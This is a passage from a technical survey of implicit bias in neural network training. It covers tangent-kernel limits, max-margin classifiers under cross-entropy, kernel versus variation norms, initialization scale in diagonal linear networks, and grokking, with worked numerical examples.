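Suppose two clusters each hold 45% of the data and two each hold 5%, and all four have means of length 1. If the variance is 0.1, the large clusters have eigenvalue 0.55 and final weight 0.82, while the small ones have eigenvalue 0.15 and final weight 0.33. If the variance is 0.001, the final weights are 0.998 for the large clusters and 0.98 for the small ones. The shortcut therefore keeps its advantage after training only if the clusters are spread out.

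In this linear case, the eigenfunctions are the main directions of variation in the data, and the formula for the final weights is ordinary least squares with unlimited data. The formula does not require a tangent kernel, and it does not describe which exact fit an overparametrized network reaches. The paper also acknowledges that faster learning does not always mean more final influence. Lengthening a mean always raises its eigenvalue but can lower its final weight.

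For nonlinear networks the evidence is experimental. Lim and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. They measured how well different labellings of 500 training images aligned with the top eigenvectors of the empirical NTK. Labels based on the shortcut aligned better than the true labels. However, they had chosen the shortcut labels by checking which labels matched the network's test predictions, so some agreement between those labels and the network was built in. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a patch in the corner as the shortcut. Enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased the patch label's alignment with the kernel of a two-layer ReLU network.

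## Classification losses and the max-margin result

The regression results depend on a loss whose minimum the network can reach. Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With two classes this is the logistic loss. On hard labels, which assign each example to one class with certainty, no finite outputs minimize this loss. The outputs and parameters therefore keep growing throughout training, and the parameters eventually leave the neighbourhood of θ₀ in which the linearization is accurate.

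### Outputs that grow without bound

Let the labels y be +1 or −1, and let uᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(yᵢf(xᵢ))) be the probability that the model gives to the wrong label on example i. Gradient flow on the summed loss gives

df(x)/dt = Σᵢ Θₜ(x, xᵢ) yᵢuᵢ

Suppose there is one example with label +1, the initial output is zero and the kernel value stays at 1. The output f at training time t then satisfies f + e^f = t + 1. It reaches 4.6 at t = 100, 9.2 at t = 10,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000, and each further hundredfold increase in t adds 4.6.

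The bootstrap argument for wide networks relies on the error shrinking exponentially, which keeps the distance the parameters travel finite. Here the error u shrinks only like 1/t, and the integral of 1/t over all time is infinite, so the argument no longer bounds that distance.

The model f(x) = θ₁θ₂x from the regression section, trained on the single example x = 1 with label +1, shows how this affects the kernel. Its tangent kernel at x = 1 is θ₁² + θ₂². The difference θ₁² − θ₂² again stays constant, so starting from (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 0), the kernel equals √(16 + 4f²). It doubles from 4 to 8 when the output reaches 3.46, after about 5.5 units of time. Starting from (20, 0), the kernel doubles from 400 only when the output reaches 346, which takes about 10¹⁴⁷ units of time. The larger start delays this change beyond any practical training run, but the kernel still grows without bound.

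### What the kernel would predict

If the kernel did stay fixed, the network would follow its linearized model, and the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues would apply with the tangent features ∇f(xᵢ, θ₀) as inputs. The linearized classifier would then converge, up to scale, to the function with the smallest RKHS norm that satisfies yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 on every example. This function is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) for the tangent kernel. It doesn't depend on the initial output f₀, just as the limit for a linear classifier doesn't depend on the initial weights.

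A kernel SVM and kernel regression trained on the same data can classify a new input differently. For example, let the training set have two points, one with features (1, 0) and label +1, and the other with features (−2, −1) and label −1. Regression must output exactly +1 and −1, so its weights are (1, −1). The SVM only requires the label times the output to be at least 1 for each point, and the shorter weight vector (1, 0) satisfies this with outputs of 1 and −2. On a new input with features (1, 2), regression outputs −1 and the SVM outputs +1.

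For a network, the predicted result depends on whether the width m or the training time T goes to infinity first. When T is fixed and m grows, the training signal up to time T is bounded, because the slopes of the logistic loss never exceed 1 in size. By the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, the kernel then stays at its limit throughout the interval. The infinitely wide network therefore performs kernel logistic regression up to any finite T, and letting T grow afterwards gives the kernel SVM. If T grows first, at a fixed width, this argument doesn't apply, because it requires T to stay fixed while m grows.

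We can roughly estimate how much the kernel changes during training. Let γ be the largest margin that a function of RKHS norm 1 can achieve. By time t, the parameters of the linearized model have moved a distance of about (log t)/γ, and the kernel of a network of width m changes by about 1/√m per unit of distance. The total change is therefore of order (log t)/(γ√m), so the logarithm of the time needed for a given change is proportional to γ√m. If the change first became noticeable at t = 10,000 for some width, it would become noticeable only at about t = 100 million in a network four times as wide.

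The classifier also needs a long time to come close to the SVM, because its direction converges at the same logarithmic rate as a linear classifier's, and ordinary step sizes cannot improve that rate. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) reports simulations of linear classifiers in which the weight vector did most of its turning early, while its length kept growing slowly. Bao's theorem for this early phase is weaker than the simulations. For inputs of length at most 1, it guarantees that the cosine of the angle between the weights and the max-margin direction reaches about γ in general and about √γ for favourable datasets. When γ is 0.1, these values are 0.1 and 0.32. A wide network therefore matches the kernel SVM closely only if log t is large but much smaller than γ√m. At ordinary training times, kernel logistic regression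 stopped at the same time describes the network better.

### No finite width is enough

Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that the tangent kernel of a finite network cannot stay near its infinite-width limit throughout training. Their theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks with biases and a simplified residual network, in which each layer adds its output to its input. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix on n distinct training inputs. For every width, starting point and assignment of labels, some kernel value differs from its limit by at least λ₀/(2n²) at some time during gradient flow. The proof is by contradiction.

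1. Suppose that every kernel value between training inputs stays within λ₀/(2n²) of its limit. The matrix has n² entries, so its smallest eigenvalue can fall by at most λ₀/2, and it stays at or above λ₀/2.
2. The loss then falls at a rate of at least (λ₀/2)‖u‖², where u is the vector of wrong-label probabilities. If the loss levelled off above zero, ‖u‖ would stay above some positive number and the loss would keep falling at a fixed rate until it was negative, which is impossible. So the loss tends to zero, and yᵢf(xᵢ) tends to infinity on every example.
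3. The output is a sum over the m units of the last hidden layer, each contributing its activation times its output weight. A finite sum can grow without bound only if one of its terms does, so some unit's activation is unbounded, or its output weight is unbounded while the unit is active.
4. Both quantities appear squared in Θₜ(xᵢ, xᵢ). The derivative of the output with respect to an output weight is that unit's activation, and the derivative with respect to a unit's bias is proportional to its output weight. The kernel value is therefore unbounded, which contradicts the assumption.

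Step 3 uses the finite width. With infinitely many units, the output could grow while each unit's share stayed negligible.

The bound λ₀/(2n²) is small, about 0.0001 for 16 examples and λ₀ = 0.05. But the proof supports a stronger conclusion, because steps 2 to 4 require only that the smallest eigenvalue stay above some positive number. Either the kernel grows without bound or its smallest eigenvalue comes arbitrarily close to zero, and both are large departures from a fixed positive definite kernel. Yu and colleagues do not determine which happens, and their theorem gives no time by which the departure occurs.

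Their experiments suggest unbounded growth. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 2,000 units on six evenly spaced points of the unit circle with alternating labels. Over 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), the outputs at all six points kept growing and the kernel moved away from its initial shape. They also trained a four-layer network of width 500 to separate odd from even MNIST digits for 100,000 epochs, and the kernel values at three selected inputs kept rising. Each experiment used only one width, so neither tests how the time of departure depends on width.

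Yu and colleagues contrast their result with those of Ji and Telgarsky (2020) and Taheri and Thrampoulidis (2024), who fix the training time, let the width grow, and show that the trained networks predict well on new data under weak conditions. The results are compatible because a network that is wide enough for a given stopping time nearly keeps its initial kernel until then, even though the kernel of any fixed-width network moves away if training runs long enough. A wide network can reach a small loss before its kernel changes much, because a loss of ε on an example requires an output of only about log(1/ε), or 4.6 for a loss of 0.01.

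### A penalty on the distance from the start

Training can also stay near θ₀ indefinitely if something stops the outputs from growing. Plenk and colleagues add the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖², with β > 0, to the cross-entropy loss. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is bounded because the wrong-label probabilities never exceed 1, while the gradient of the penalty grows with distance from θ₀. The two balance at a finite distance.

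The rest of the proof follows the squared-loss proof, with β replacing the smallest kernel eigenvalue. The second derivative of the penalized loss with respect to the parameters is the sum of three terms: a non-negative term, because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs; a term of order 1/√m from the network's curvature; and β from the penalty. In a wide enough network, the sum is at least β/2 in every direction, so the gradient shrinks exponentially and the parameters move a finite distance. This gives the uniform bound on the gap between the network and its linearized model. Unlike the unpenalized regression proof, this argument does not need an invertible kernel matrix.

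Ordinary weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, does not have this effect. Under gradient flow, it drives the output of an infinitely wide network to zero everywhere, according to a result of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari cited by Plenk and colleagues.

Plenk and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment with odd and even digits. Without a penalty the kernel diverged, as Yu and colleagues had found. With β = 0.01 it stayed almost constant, even though the network was not especially wide.

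At infinite width, the trained network is the solution of penalized kernel logistic regression:

minimize Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢg(xᵢ))) + ½β‖g − f₀‖²

where the norm is the RKHS norm of the tangent kernel. Setting the derivative to zero gives

g(x) = f₀(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ yᵢuᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ)

Each example's weight in the solution is proportional to the probability that the final model gives to the wrong label for that example. The solution also includes the initial output f₀, as in regression.

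As β shrinks, this solution approaches the kernel SVM in direction, again because of the exponential tail. Among functions of RKHS norm R, the best margin is γR, which gives a loss of about e^(−γR). A direction with a smaller margin γ′ has a loss larger by a factor of about e^((γ − γ′)R), which increases without bound as the shrinking penalty allows R to grow. Bao notes that this limit of penalized classifiers is a classical result.

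For a network, the max-margin limit therefore holds if the width goes to infinity first and β goes to zero afterwards. The theorem does not establish this limit at a fixed width, because its constants grow as β shrinks. The radius that the proof allows grows like 1/β and the bound on the gap like 1/β³, so the width that guarantees a given accuracy grows like 1/β⁶, up to logarithms. For β = 0.01 this factor is 10¹². In the linearized model the parameters move a distance of only about log(1/β)/γ, so the width actually needed should be far smaller, as the MNIST experiment suggests.

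### Label smoothing gives a regression solution

The other remedy that Plenk and colleagues analyze is label smoothing, which replaces hard labels with targets such as 95% for the correct class and 5% for the other. Cross-entropy then reaches its minimum at a finite output, the one whose probability equals the target (log 19 ≈ 2.94 for 95%). The same bound on the gap to the linearized model holds without a penalty. With more than two classes, adding the same number to all the outputs leaves the probabilities unchanged, so in the usual parametrization the theorem compares the outputs after subtracting their mean.

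This remedy leads to a different solution, even in the limit of very little smoothing. Since the minimum is finite, the regression theorem applies, and training ends at the kernel regression solution, which is the function closest to f₀ that returns exactly +2.94 or −2.94 on each training example. Weaker smoothing increases the magnitude of both targets, so the classifier approaches the direction of kernel regression on labels of ±1. Training leads to the SVM only if there is no smoothing from the start.

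The table shows where the linearized model from the earlier example ends up when it starts from zero. The two classes have features (1, 0) and (−2, −1), and the test input has features (1, 2).

| Training loss | Final weights | Output on the test input |
|---|---|---|
| Squared loss, targets ±1 | (1, −1) | −1 |
| Cross-entropy, smoothed to 95% | (2.94, −2.94) | −2.94 |
| Cross-entropy, penalty β = 0.1 | (1.82, 0.21) | 2.24 |
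| Cross-entropy, penalty β = 0.001 | (5.25, 0.03) | 5.31 |
| Cross-entropy, hard labels, no penalty | unbounded, direction (1, 0) | grows without bound |

The proof for smoothed labels is also much weaker in practice. It requires the gradient to be large whenever the loss is above its minimum, and it gives a constant proportional to e^(−K/p), where K bounds the initial total loss and p is the smallest target probability. With ten examples, zero initial output and p = 0.05, the constant is around 10⁻⁶⁰, and a smaller constant requires a wider network. In the MNIST test with smoothing, the kernel settled but had moved noticeably from its initial value. Plenk and colleagues attribute this movement to the width that the theorem requires.

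Plenk and colleagues' results concern the outputs before the softmax, the function that turns outputs into probabilities. They count it as part of the loss because the kernel would keep changing if the softmax were inside the model, for the reason Liu and colleagues gave. On a small dataset with three classes, the kernel of the outputs before the softmax stayed constant, but the kernel of the probabilities did not.

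### Margins after the kernel regime

Without a penalty or softened labels, a finite network eventually leaves the kernel regime, and describing its later training requires a different theory. Such a theory exists for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by c > 0 multiplies the output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers.

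Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, showed that the parameters of such a network converge in direction to a critical point of the problem

minimize ‖θ‖² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ, θ) ≥ 1 for every i

This has the form of the SVM problem, with the network f in place of its linearization and the norm measured from zero instead of from θ₀, which again becomes negligible as the parameters grow. Because the problem is not convex, a critical point need not have the largest margin, and the starting point can still affect which critical point training reaches.

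Chizat and Bach (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks*, give a sharper description of the limit of gradient descent for infinitely wide networks with one hidden layer and the prefactor 1/m, the scaling under which units move substantially. The limit solves a convex max-margin problem whose norm on functions is not an RKHS norm.

### Two norms for the same network

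Both norms start from writing a function as a weighted combination of units whose input weights η lie on the unit sphere:

f(x) = ∫ a(η) σ(η·x) dτ(η)

Here σ is the ReLU, τ is the uniform distribution on the sphere and a(η) is the weight on the unit in direction η. Many choices of a can give the same function. The RKHS norm is the smallest value of √(∫ a² dτ) over these choices. The variation norm is the smallest value of ∫ |a| dτ when a may also concentrate on single directions.

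If a equals 1 everywhere, both integrals are 1. If the same total weight is concentrated on 1% of the directions, with a = 100 there and zero elsewhere, the integral of |a| is still 1 but the integral of a² is 100. As the weight concentrates on a single unit, the first integral stays at 1 and the second goes to infinity. The RKHS norm therefore heavily penalizes a classifier that relies on a few well-chosen units, while the variation norm does not. The penalties on absolute and squared curvature for networks with one input differ in the same way.

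The norm that training minimizes depends on which layers are trained. According to *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021), training only the output layer gives the separating function with the smallest RKHS norm, and the infinite-width and infinite-time limits can be taken in either order. In this case the model is linear in its trainable weights at every width, so the linear description holds however far the weights move. Training both layers gives the separating function with the smallest variation norm, if the classifier converges.

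The growth of individual units explains the difference. When only the output layer trains, each weight grows at a rate that depends on how well its unit's direction fits the examples with the most remaining error, and not on the weight's current size, so the weight spreads across all well-aligned directions. When both layers train, a unit of length r contributes r² times the output of a unit of length one, and r grows at a rate proportional to r. Units with slightly better directions therefore outgrow the others exponentially, and the weight concentrates on them.

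The RKHS norm for training the output layer alone differs from the tangent kernel's norm for training both layers. The tangent kernel's RKHS is larger and includes rougher functions. A wide network can thus approach three different max-margin classifiers, depending on which layers train and on the scaling.

### What the theorem assumes

When both layers train, Chizat and Bach prove that the limit has the largest possible margin for its variation norm, which is stronger than proving that it is a critical point. The theorem assumes that the distribution of the units' directions, weighted by squared length, converges, and that the relative weights of the examples in the gradient also converge. Chizat and Bach leave proving either convergence as an open problem.

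The initial units must also cover all directions, as Gaussian weights do. If the units started identical, they would stay identical, and the network could never learn more than one direction. The main theorem needs a differentiable activation, so it covers the squared ReLU but not the ReLU. For the ReLU, Chizat and Bach prove a partial version that uses a particular initialization, a continuous data distribution instead of a finite training set, and a further assumption they consider too strong.

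The theorem gives no bound on the number of units or the training time needed, and it covers only networks with one hidden layer. Chizat and Bach give rates for two simplified versions of training. If the directions of the units stay fixed and only their lengths train, the best margin reached so far approaches its maximum at a rate of about (log t)/√t. If only the output layer trains, the rate is 1/√t for suitable step sizes.

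### Simulations with both layers and with one

To compare the two biases, Chizat and Bach trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units on artificial data. The first two coordinates placed each input in one of nine small disks on a 3 × 3 grid, and each disk had a random class. The other coordinates were uniform noise.

In two dimensions, with no noise coordinates, training both layers gave piecewise linear decision boundaries, while training only the output layer gave smooth ones. In 15 dimensions, training both layers gave lower test error, averaged over 20 runs, across training set sizes. It also gave lower test error as the number of dimensions varied, with 256 training examples.

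Chizat and Bach also prove a bound on the test error that matches this pattern. If the classes are Δ apart after a projection onto the best r dimensions, and no input is longer than R, the bound for the variation norm grows roughly like (R/Δ)^((r + 3)/2)/√n, where n is the number of examples. For the RKHS norm, the same bound holds only with r equal to the full dimension. In the 15-dimensional experiment the exponents are 2.5 and 9, so halving the distance between the classes multiplies the first bound by about 6 and the second by about 500. Because these are upper bounds, they do not prove that the kernel classifier must do worse.

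In another simulation, Chizat and Bach trained both layers of a ReLU network on two-dimensional data, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 40. The classifier first approached the max-margin classifier of the tangent kernel, as the linearized model predicts, then moved away and converged to the max-margin classifier for the variation norm. The first stage appears only if the initial step size is inversely proportional to the scale of the starting weights.

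## How initialization scale, step size and training time change the bias

The size of the starting weights, the step size and the length of training affect whether and when a network moves away from the solution that its initial tangent kernel predicts, as in the last simulation. We can calculate these effects exactly in a few very simple models.

### A linear model with squared weights

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analyze the model

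f(x) = Σᵢ (uᵢ² − vᵢ²) xᵢ

This model is linear in its input, with weights βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ², but not in its parameters u and v. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network because it is equivalent to a two-layer network without an activation in which each hidden unit connects to only one input. All parameters start at the same value α, the initialization scale, so the initial output is zero for every α.

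The tangent kernel at the start of training is 8α² x·z, a multiple of the kernel of ordinary linear regression. If the kernel stayed fixed, training would end at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that fit the data.

Under gradient flow, each parameter changes at a rate proportional to its own size. At any time uᵢ therefore equals α times an exponential factor, and vᵢ equals α divided by the same factor. With one training example this gives

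βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν)

where sinh z = (e^z − e^(−z))/2, and ν is proportional to the error added up over training. With several examples, a combination of the training inputs replaces xν. So the weights themselves no longer stay in the span of the training inputs, as they do in linear regression, but the transformed weights arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) do.

This is enough to identify the penalty. A fitting solution minimizes a convex function Q if the gradient of Q at that point lies in the span of the training inputs. Choosing Q so that its derivatives are arcsinh(βᵢ/2α²) gives

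Q_α(β) = α² Σᵢ q(βᵢ/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z arcsinh(z/2)

Woodworth and colleagues prove that if gradient flow reaches an exact fit, that fit has the smallest Q_α of all exact fits. For small z, q(z) is about z²/4, so for large α, Q_α is roughly proportional to the sum of squared weights. For large z, q(z) grows like |z| log|z|, and as α shrinks to zero, a rescaled Q_α approaches the sum of the weights' absolute values.

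In the two-weight example, the training input is (1, 2) and the target is 1, so ν must satisfy 2α²(sinh ν + 2 sinh 2ν) = 1. The table shows the solutions for several starting scales.

| α | Final weights β | Sum of squares | Sum of absolute values | Output on (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.200, 0.400) | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.199, 0.400) | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | (0.067, 0.467) | 0.222 | 0.533 | 0.60 |
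| 0.01 | (0.007, 0.496) | 0.247 | 0.504 | 0.51 |
| → 0 | (0, 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.50 |

With a small initialization, the model uses only the second input coordinate, which is twice as large as the first in the training example and so needs only half the weight.

### Sparse solutions

The sum of absolute weights, like the penalty on absolute curvature, is not the RKHS norm of any kernel. Every RKHS norm satisfies the parallelogram law, ‖a + b‖² + ‖a − b‖² = 2‖a‖² + 2‖b‖², but for a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1), the sum of absolute weights gives 8 on the left and 4 on the right.

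The difference matters most when only a few of many input coordinates affect the target. Woodworth and colleagues consider inputs with d random Gaussian coordinates, of which only r affect the output. The solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients predicts well from on the order of r log d examples, whereas the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients needs on the order of d. For r = 5 and d = 1,000, r log d is about 35.

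Kernel regression does badly here because its solution is always a combination of the training inputs, whatever the targets are. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, these combinations form a random 100-dimensional subspace, which contains on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true weight vector. The model therefore misses about 90% of the signal, even though it fits the training data exactly. Minimizing the absolute sum of the weights can instead select different coordinates for different targets.

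### How small the start has to be

The large-α limit is easier to reach than the small-α limit. To bring the sum of squares within 10% of its minimum, the theorem of Woodworth and colleagues requires an α of only about 7 when the shortest solution has length 1. To bring the absolute sum within 10% of a minimum of 1 in 100 dimensions, it requires α below e^(−1000), or about 10⁻⁴³⁴.

This second requirement is sufficient but far from necessary. Woodworth and colleagues also prove that some upper limit on α is needed for Q_α to approximate the absolute sum for all weight vectors at once. This is because, for small α, Q_α is lower for a spread-out vector than for a concentrated one with the same absolute sum. Per unit of absolute weight, the penalty is log(1/α²) − 1 for the vector (1, 0, …, 0) and ½ log d lower for the vector whose d entries all equal 1/√d. In 100 dimensions, the two values are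 within 10% of each other only when α is below about 6 × 10⁻⁶, and within 1% only when it is below about 10⁻⁵⁰.

How much this matters depends on the data. In the example, the first weight is about 0.7α for small α, so α = 0.014 brings it down to 0.01. If the training input were (1, 1.1), the two coordinates would be almost equally useful, and α would have to be about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to bring the first weight down to 0.01.

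A very small start also slows training, because the parameters begin near zero, a saddle point where the gradient vanishes. Woodworth and colleagues therefore recommend the largest α that still gives good predictions. In their simulations, this value was extremely small when there were just enough examples for the absolute sum to succeed, but much larger with only slightly more examples.

The penalty differs from the distance the parameters travel. Minimizing that distance among parameters that fit the data also amounts to minimizing the sum of squares when α is large and the sum of absolute values when α is small. However, it approaches the sum of absolute values much faster than the penalty does, at a polynomial rate in α.

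Replacing the squares with the powers uᵢᴰ and vᵢᴰ, which corresponds to D layers, leaves both limits the same, but the added depth makes the sparse limit easier to reach. For D ≥ 3, a polynomially small α is enough.

### Starting weights of unequal size

If the parameters start at different values αwᵢ, the penalty for large α becomes the sum of βᵢ²/wᵢ². For small α, the penalty in the two-layer model is still the sum of |βᵢ|. Woodworth and colleagues concluded that the details of the initialization matter in the kernel regime but not in the limit of small α.

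Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, show that this is no longer true in general with three or more layers, where each weight βᵢ is the product of three or more separate parameters. In the small-start limit, their model minimizes a weighted sum of absolute values, and the weighting depends on the ratios between the starting parameters.

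In this explanation, the training error hardly changes while all the weights are tiny, so each weight grows at a speed set by how well its input coordinate correlates with the targets. The time a weight needs to reach a noticeable size also depends on its starting parameters. The fastest weight grows first while the others stay near zero, and the model fits the data as well as it can with that one weight before the next one emerges.

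For the training input (1, 2), the second weight grows twice as fast as the first. But in a three-layer model, the growth time is inversely proportional to the size of the starting parameters. If all the starting parameters of the first weight are more than twice as large as those of the second, the first weight grows large sooner and fits the example alone. Training then ends near (1, 0) instead of (0, 0.5), however small the overall scale α. In the two-layer model, growth is exponential and takes a time of order log(1/α). Doubling the starting parameters changes that time only by a constant, so the first weight's advantage disappears as α shrinks.

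*On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (Azulay, Moroshko et al., 2021) studies a two-layer diagonal network whose layers start at different sizes. If a and b are the starting sizes of a unit's input and output weights, the penalty has the same form as Q_α, with α² replaced by (a² + b²)/2. Networks with the same product ab can therefore be in different regimes. With a = b = 0.1, the two-weight example ends at (0.067, 0.467), as in the table. With a = 0.001 and b = 10, the product is the same, but the model behaves as if α were about 7 and ends at (0.200, 0.400).

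With such unequal layers, training moves the small weight a long way relative to its size and hardly changes the large one. The large weight acts as a fixed feature, and the model is nearly linear in the small one. In simulations with 1,000 inputs, 5 of them relevant, and 100 examples, Azulay and colleagues found that a strong imbalance between the layers produced kernel-like solutions with high test error even when the overall scale was very small. They recommend layers with weights of similar size, which Xavier initialization roughly provides.

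A kernel norm can still describe the bias when training leaves the kernel regime. Azulay and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very small initial weights, a fully connected two-layer linear network learns the solution with the smallest ℓ2 norm among those that fit the data, even though the tangent kernel changes a great deal during training. They call this limit the anti-NTK regime.

### ReLU networks at different scales

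According to *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), the training of a ReLU network separates into two parts. One changes the size of each unit's weights in both layers and follows the same equations as a diagonal linear network. The other changes the direction of each unit's input weights and has no counterpart in a diagonal network. For ReLU networks, the evidence on initialization scale is mostly experimental.

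Woodworth and colleagues trained ReLU networks of depth 2, 3 and 5, with 30 units per layer, on ten points on a circle labelled by a network with three hidden units. They multiplied the standard starting weights by a factor α. When α was large, the tangent features pointed in nearly the same direction at the end of training as at the start. When α was smaller, their direction changed, and the test error could be lower.

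They also trained a network with one input and 10,000 hidden units at several initialization scales. Small initializations gave straight lines between the data points, regardless of the relative size of the two layers. Large initializations gave smooth curves resembling cubic splines, and the shape of these curves depended on the relative size of the layers. The theorems on absolute and squared curvature describe these two kinds of interpolation, respectively.

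On MNIST, a network with 5,000 hidden units reached 100% training accuracy at every initialization scale α. Its test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more. Training only the output layer, with the hidden layer frozen at its random start, gave a test error of 2.7%, so training the hidden layer contributed little at large scales. A deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Both experiments used cross-entropy, which the theorem does not cover, and the MNIST runs used the learning rate that worked best on held-out data for each α.

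In all these experiments, the standard scale α = 1 was just outside the kernel regime and gave good test error. Woodworth and colleagues suspect that years of tuning initialization schemes led practitioners to this scale.

Width affects the regime too, so a wide model can be in the kernel regime without a large initial output. To separate the effect of width from that of scale, Woodworth and colleagues used matrix factorization, which represents an unknown matrix as a product UVᵀ, where U and V have k columns. If the entries of U and V start as random numbers of size α, the entries of the product start at about α²√k, because the terms in each sum partly cancel. The regime depends on α²k, which is √k times larger. With k = 10,000 and α = 0.05, the product starts with entries of only about 0.25, but α²k is 25, well inside the kernel regime.

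They tested this by training the model on 60 random entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank one, whose rows are all multiples of one row. When α²k was well below 1, training found a matrix with nearly the smallest possible sum of singular values. This sum is a matrix counterpart of the sum of absolute values, and minimizing it favours low rank. When α²k was well above 1, the missing entries stayed at their random starting values. They proved the corresponding formula only for measurements that commute, but measurements of single matrix entries generally do not.

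### Training longer in classification

With the squared loss, the initialization scale affects the final solution, but with classification losses its effect eventually disappears. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues, 2020) works out how long this takes for diagonal networks trained with the exponential loss e^(−yf(x)), which has the same tail as the logistic loss.

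In the example with one training input, the formula βᵢ = 2α² sinh(xᵢν) holds for any loss. When the output on the training example is u, the weights are therefore the regression solution for the target u. Dividing them by u gives the regression solution for target 1 with α replaced by α/√u. Longer training increases u, so it changes the direction of the weights in the same way as a smaller α.

With α = 1, the direction is that of (0.199, 0.400) when the output reaches 1. It is that of (0.067, 0.467) when the output reaches 100, but the loss is then e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. With α = 10, reaching the direction of (0.067, 0.467) requires an output of 10,000 and a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴³.

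Moroshko and colleagues prove the general version for separable data and large α. For a network of depth D, the result depends on how log(1/loss) compares with αᴰ. If log(1/loss) is much smaller, the classifier has the largest margin for the sum of squares, as the fixed tangent kernel predicts. If the two are in proportion, it has the largest margin for a penalty of the form Q_α. If log(1/loss) is much larger, it has the largest margin for the sum of absolute values. The last two results assume that the set of support vectors stays the same late in training.

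In simulations with three training points in three dimensions, the classifier followed this path when the assumption held. With a large initialization, it first approached the max-margin classifier for the sum of squares, then moved gradually to the one for the sum of absolute values. With a small initialization, it moved more directly to the second. In a case where the support vectors changed, it left the predicted path. Three-layer networks then moved toward a different solution, which depends on the sum of |βᵢ|^(2/3).

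With α = 100, leaving the kernel regime in the example with fixed support vectors required a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. With α = 1, getting close to the final classifier still required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴. Greater depth and smaller initialization raised the required loss, but it remained extremely small. At the losses reached in ordinary training, the classifier often matches neither limit. The margin theorems for homogeneous networks correctly describe the end point of training, but no practical run of these models reaches it.

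### Weight decay and grokking

Weight decay can make the change happen early enough to observe in experiments. It also offers an explanation of grokking, in which a network fits its training data perfectly while its test accuracy stays close to chance, then improves sharply on test data after much more training. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 for networks learning modular arithmetic.

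Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, trained a two-layer ReLU network of width 1,024 to add two numbers modulo 97, using 40% of the possible sums for training. Training accuracy reached 100% within a million steps, while test accuracy stayed near chance. Test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many steps. Larger starting weights or weaker weight decay delayed the jump.

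The theory covers smooth homogeneous networks with zero initial output, initial weights of large scale α and a small weight decay coefficient λ. Weight decay shrinks the parameters by the factor e^(−λt), but their direction hardly changes for a long time. Shrinking all the parameters of a homogeneous network together only rescales the tangent features, so the kernel stays nearly constant up to a scalar factor even though the parameters move far from initialization. The scale αe^(−λt) falls to about 1 at time (log α)/λ. Until shortly before then, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like its linearization.

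The theorems apply as α grows. A classifier trained for any fixed fraction below 1 of the time (log α)/λ approaches the kernel SVM, and a regression model approaches the minimum-norm kernel solution. By any fixed multiple above 1 of that time, training has come close to a critical point of a different problem, fitting the data or achieving the required margin with the smallest parameter norm. The transition is short compared with the time before it. For α = 100 and λ = 0.001, it happens at a time of about 4,600. Doubling α adds only about 700 to this, while halving λ doubles it.

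For diagonal networks, the second problem favours sparse weights. Lyu and colleagues trained one on 256 examples, each with 100,000 inputs, of which only three determined the label. The network soon classified all the training examples correctly but did not predict well on new ones until later, when its test accuracy rose to 100%. They also trained a matrix factorization model on 5% of the entries of a multiplication table, which is a rank-one matrix. The model fitted these entries in about ten steps, but the test loss fell only after about a million. They proved that in the kernel phase the model fills the missing entries with zeros.

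Longer training can make the solution worse. Lyu and colleagues generated data with a large Euclidean margin, which suited the kernel phase. The network reached 100% test accuracy early, but its accuracy dropped to nearly 50% after longer training, which they call misgrokking. Their theory is also limited as a general account of grokking, because it excludes the ReLU used in their modular addition experiment and guarantees only a critical point, not the smallest parameters. Without weight decay, the modular addition network still reached perfect test accuracy eventually, but gradually.

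*Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) also varies the bias through the starting scale. In diagonal networks trained on 2,000 noisy examples with 10,000 inputs, training close to an exact fit helped more when the starting scale favoured sparsity more strongly, roughly in the order the theory predicts.

### The first phase of training

Early in training, a network can be even simpler than its linearization. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020) prove in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* that, for many kinds of high-dimensional data, a two-layer network at first makes almost the same predictions as a linear model of the raw inputs. If the output layer is trained, the linear model needs an extra feature that depends on the norm of the input.

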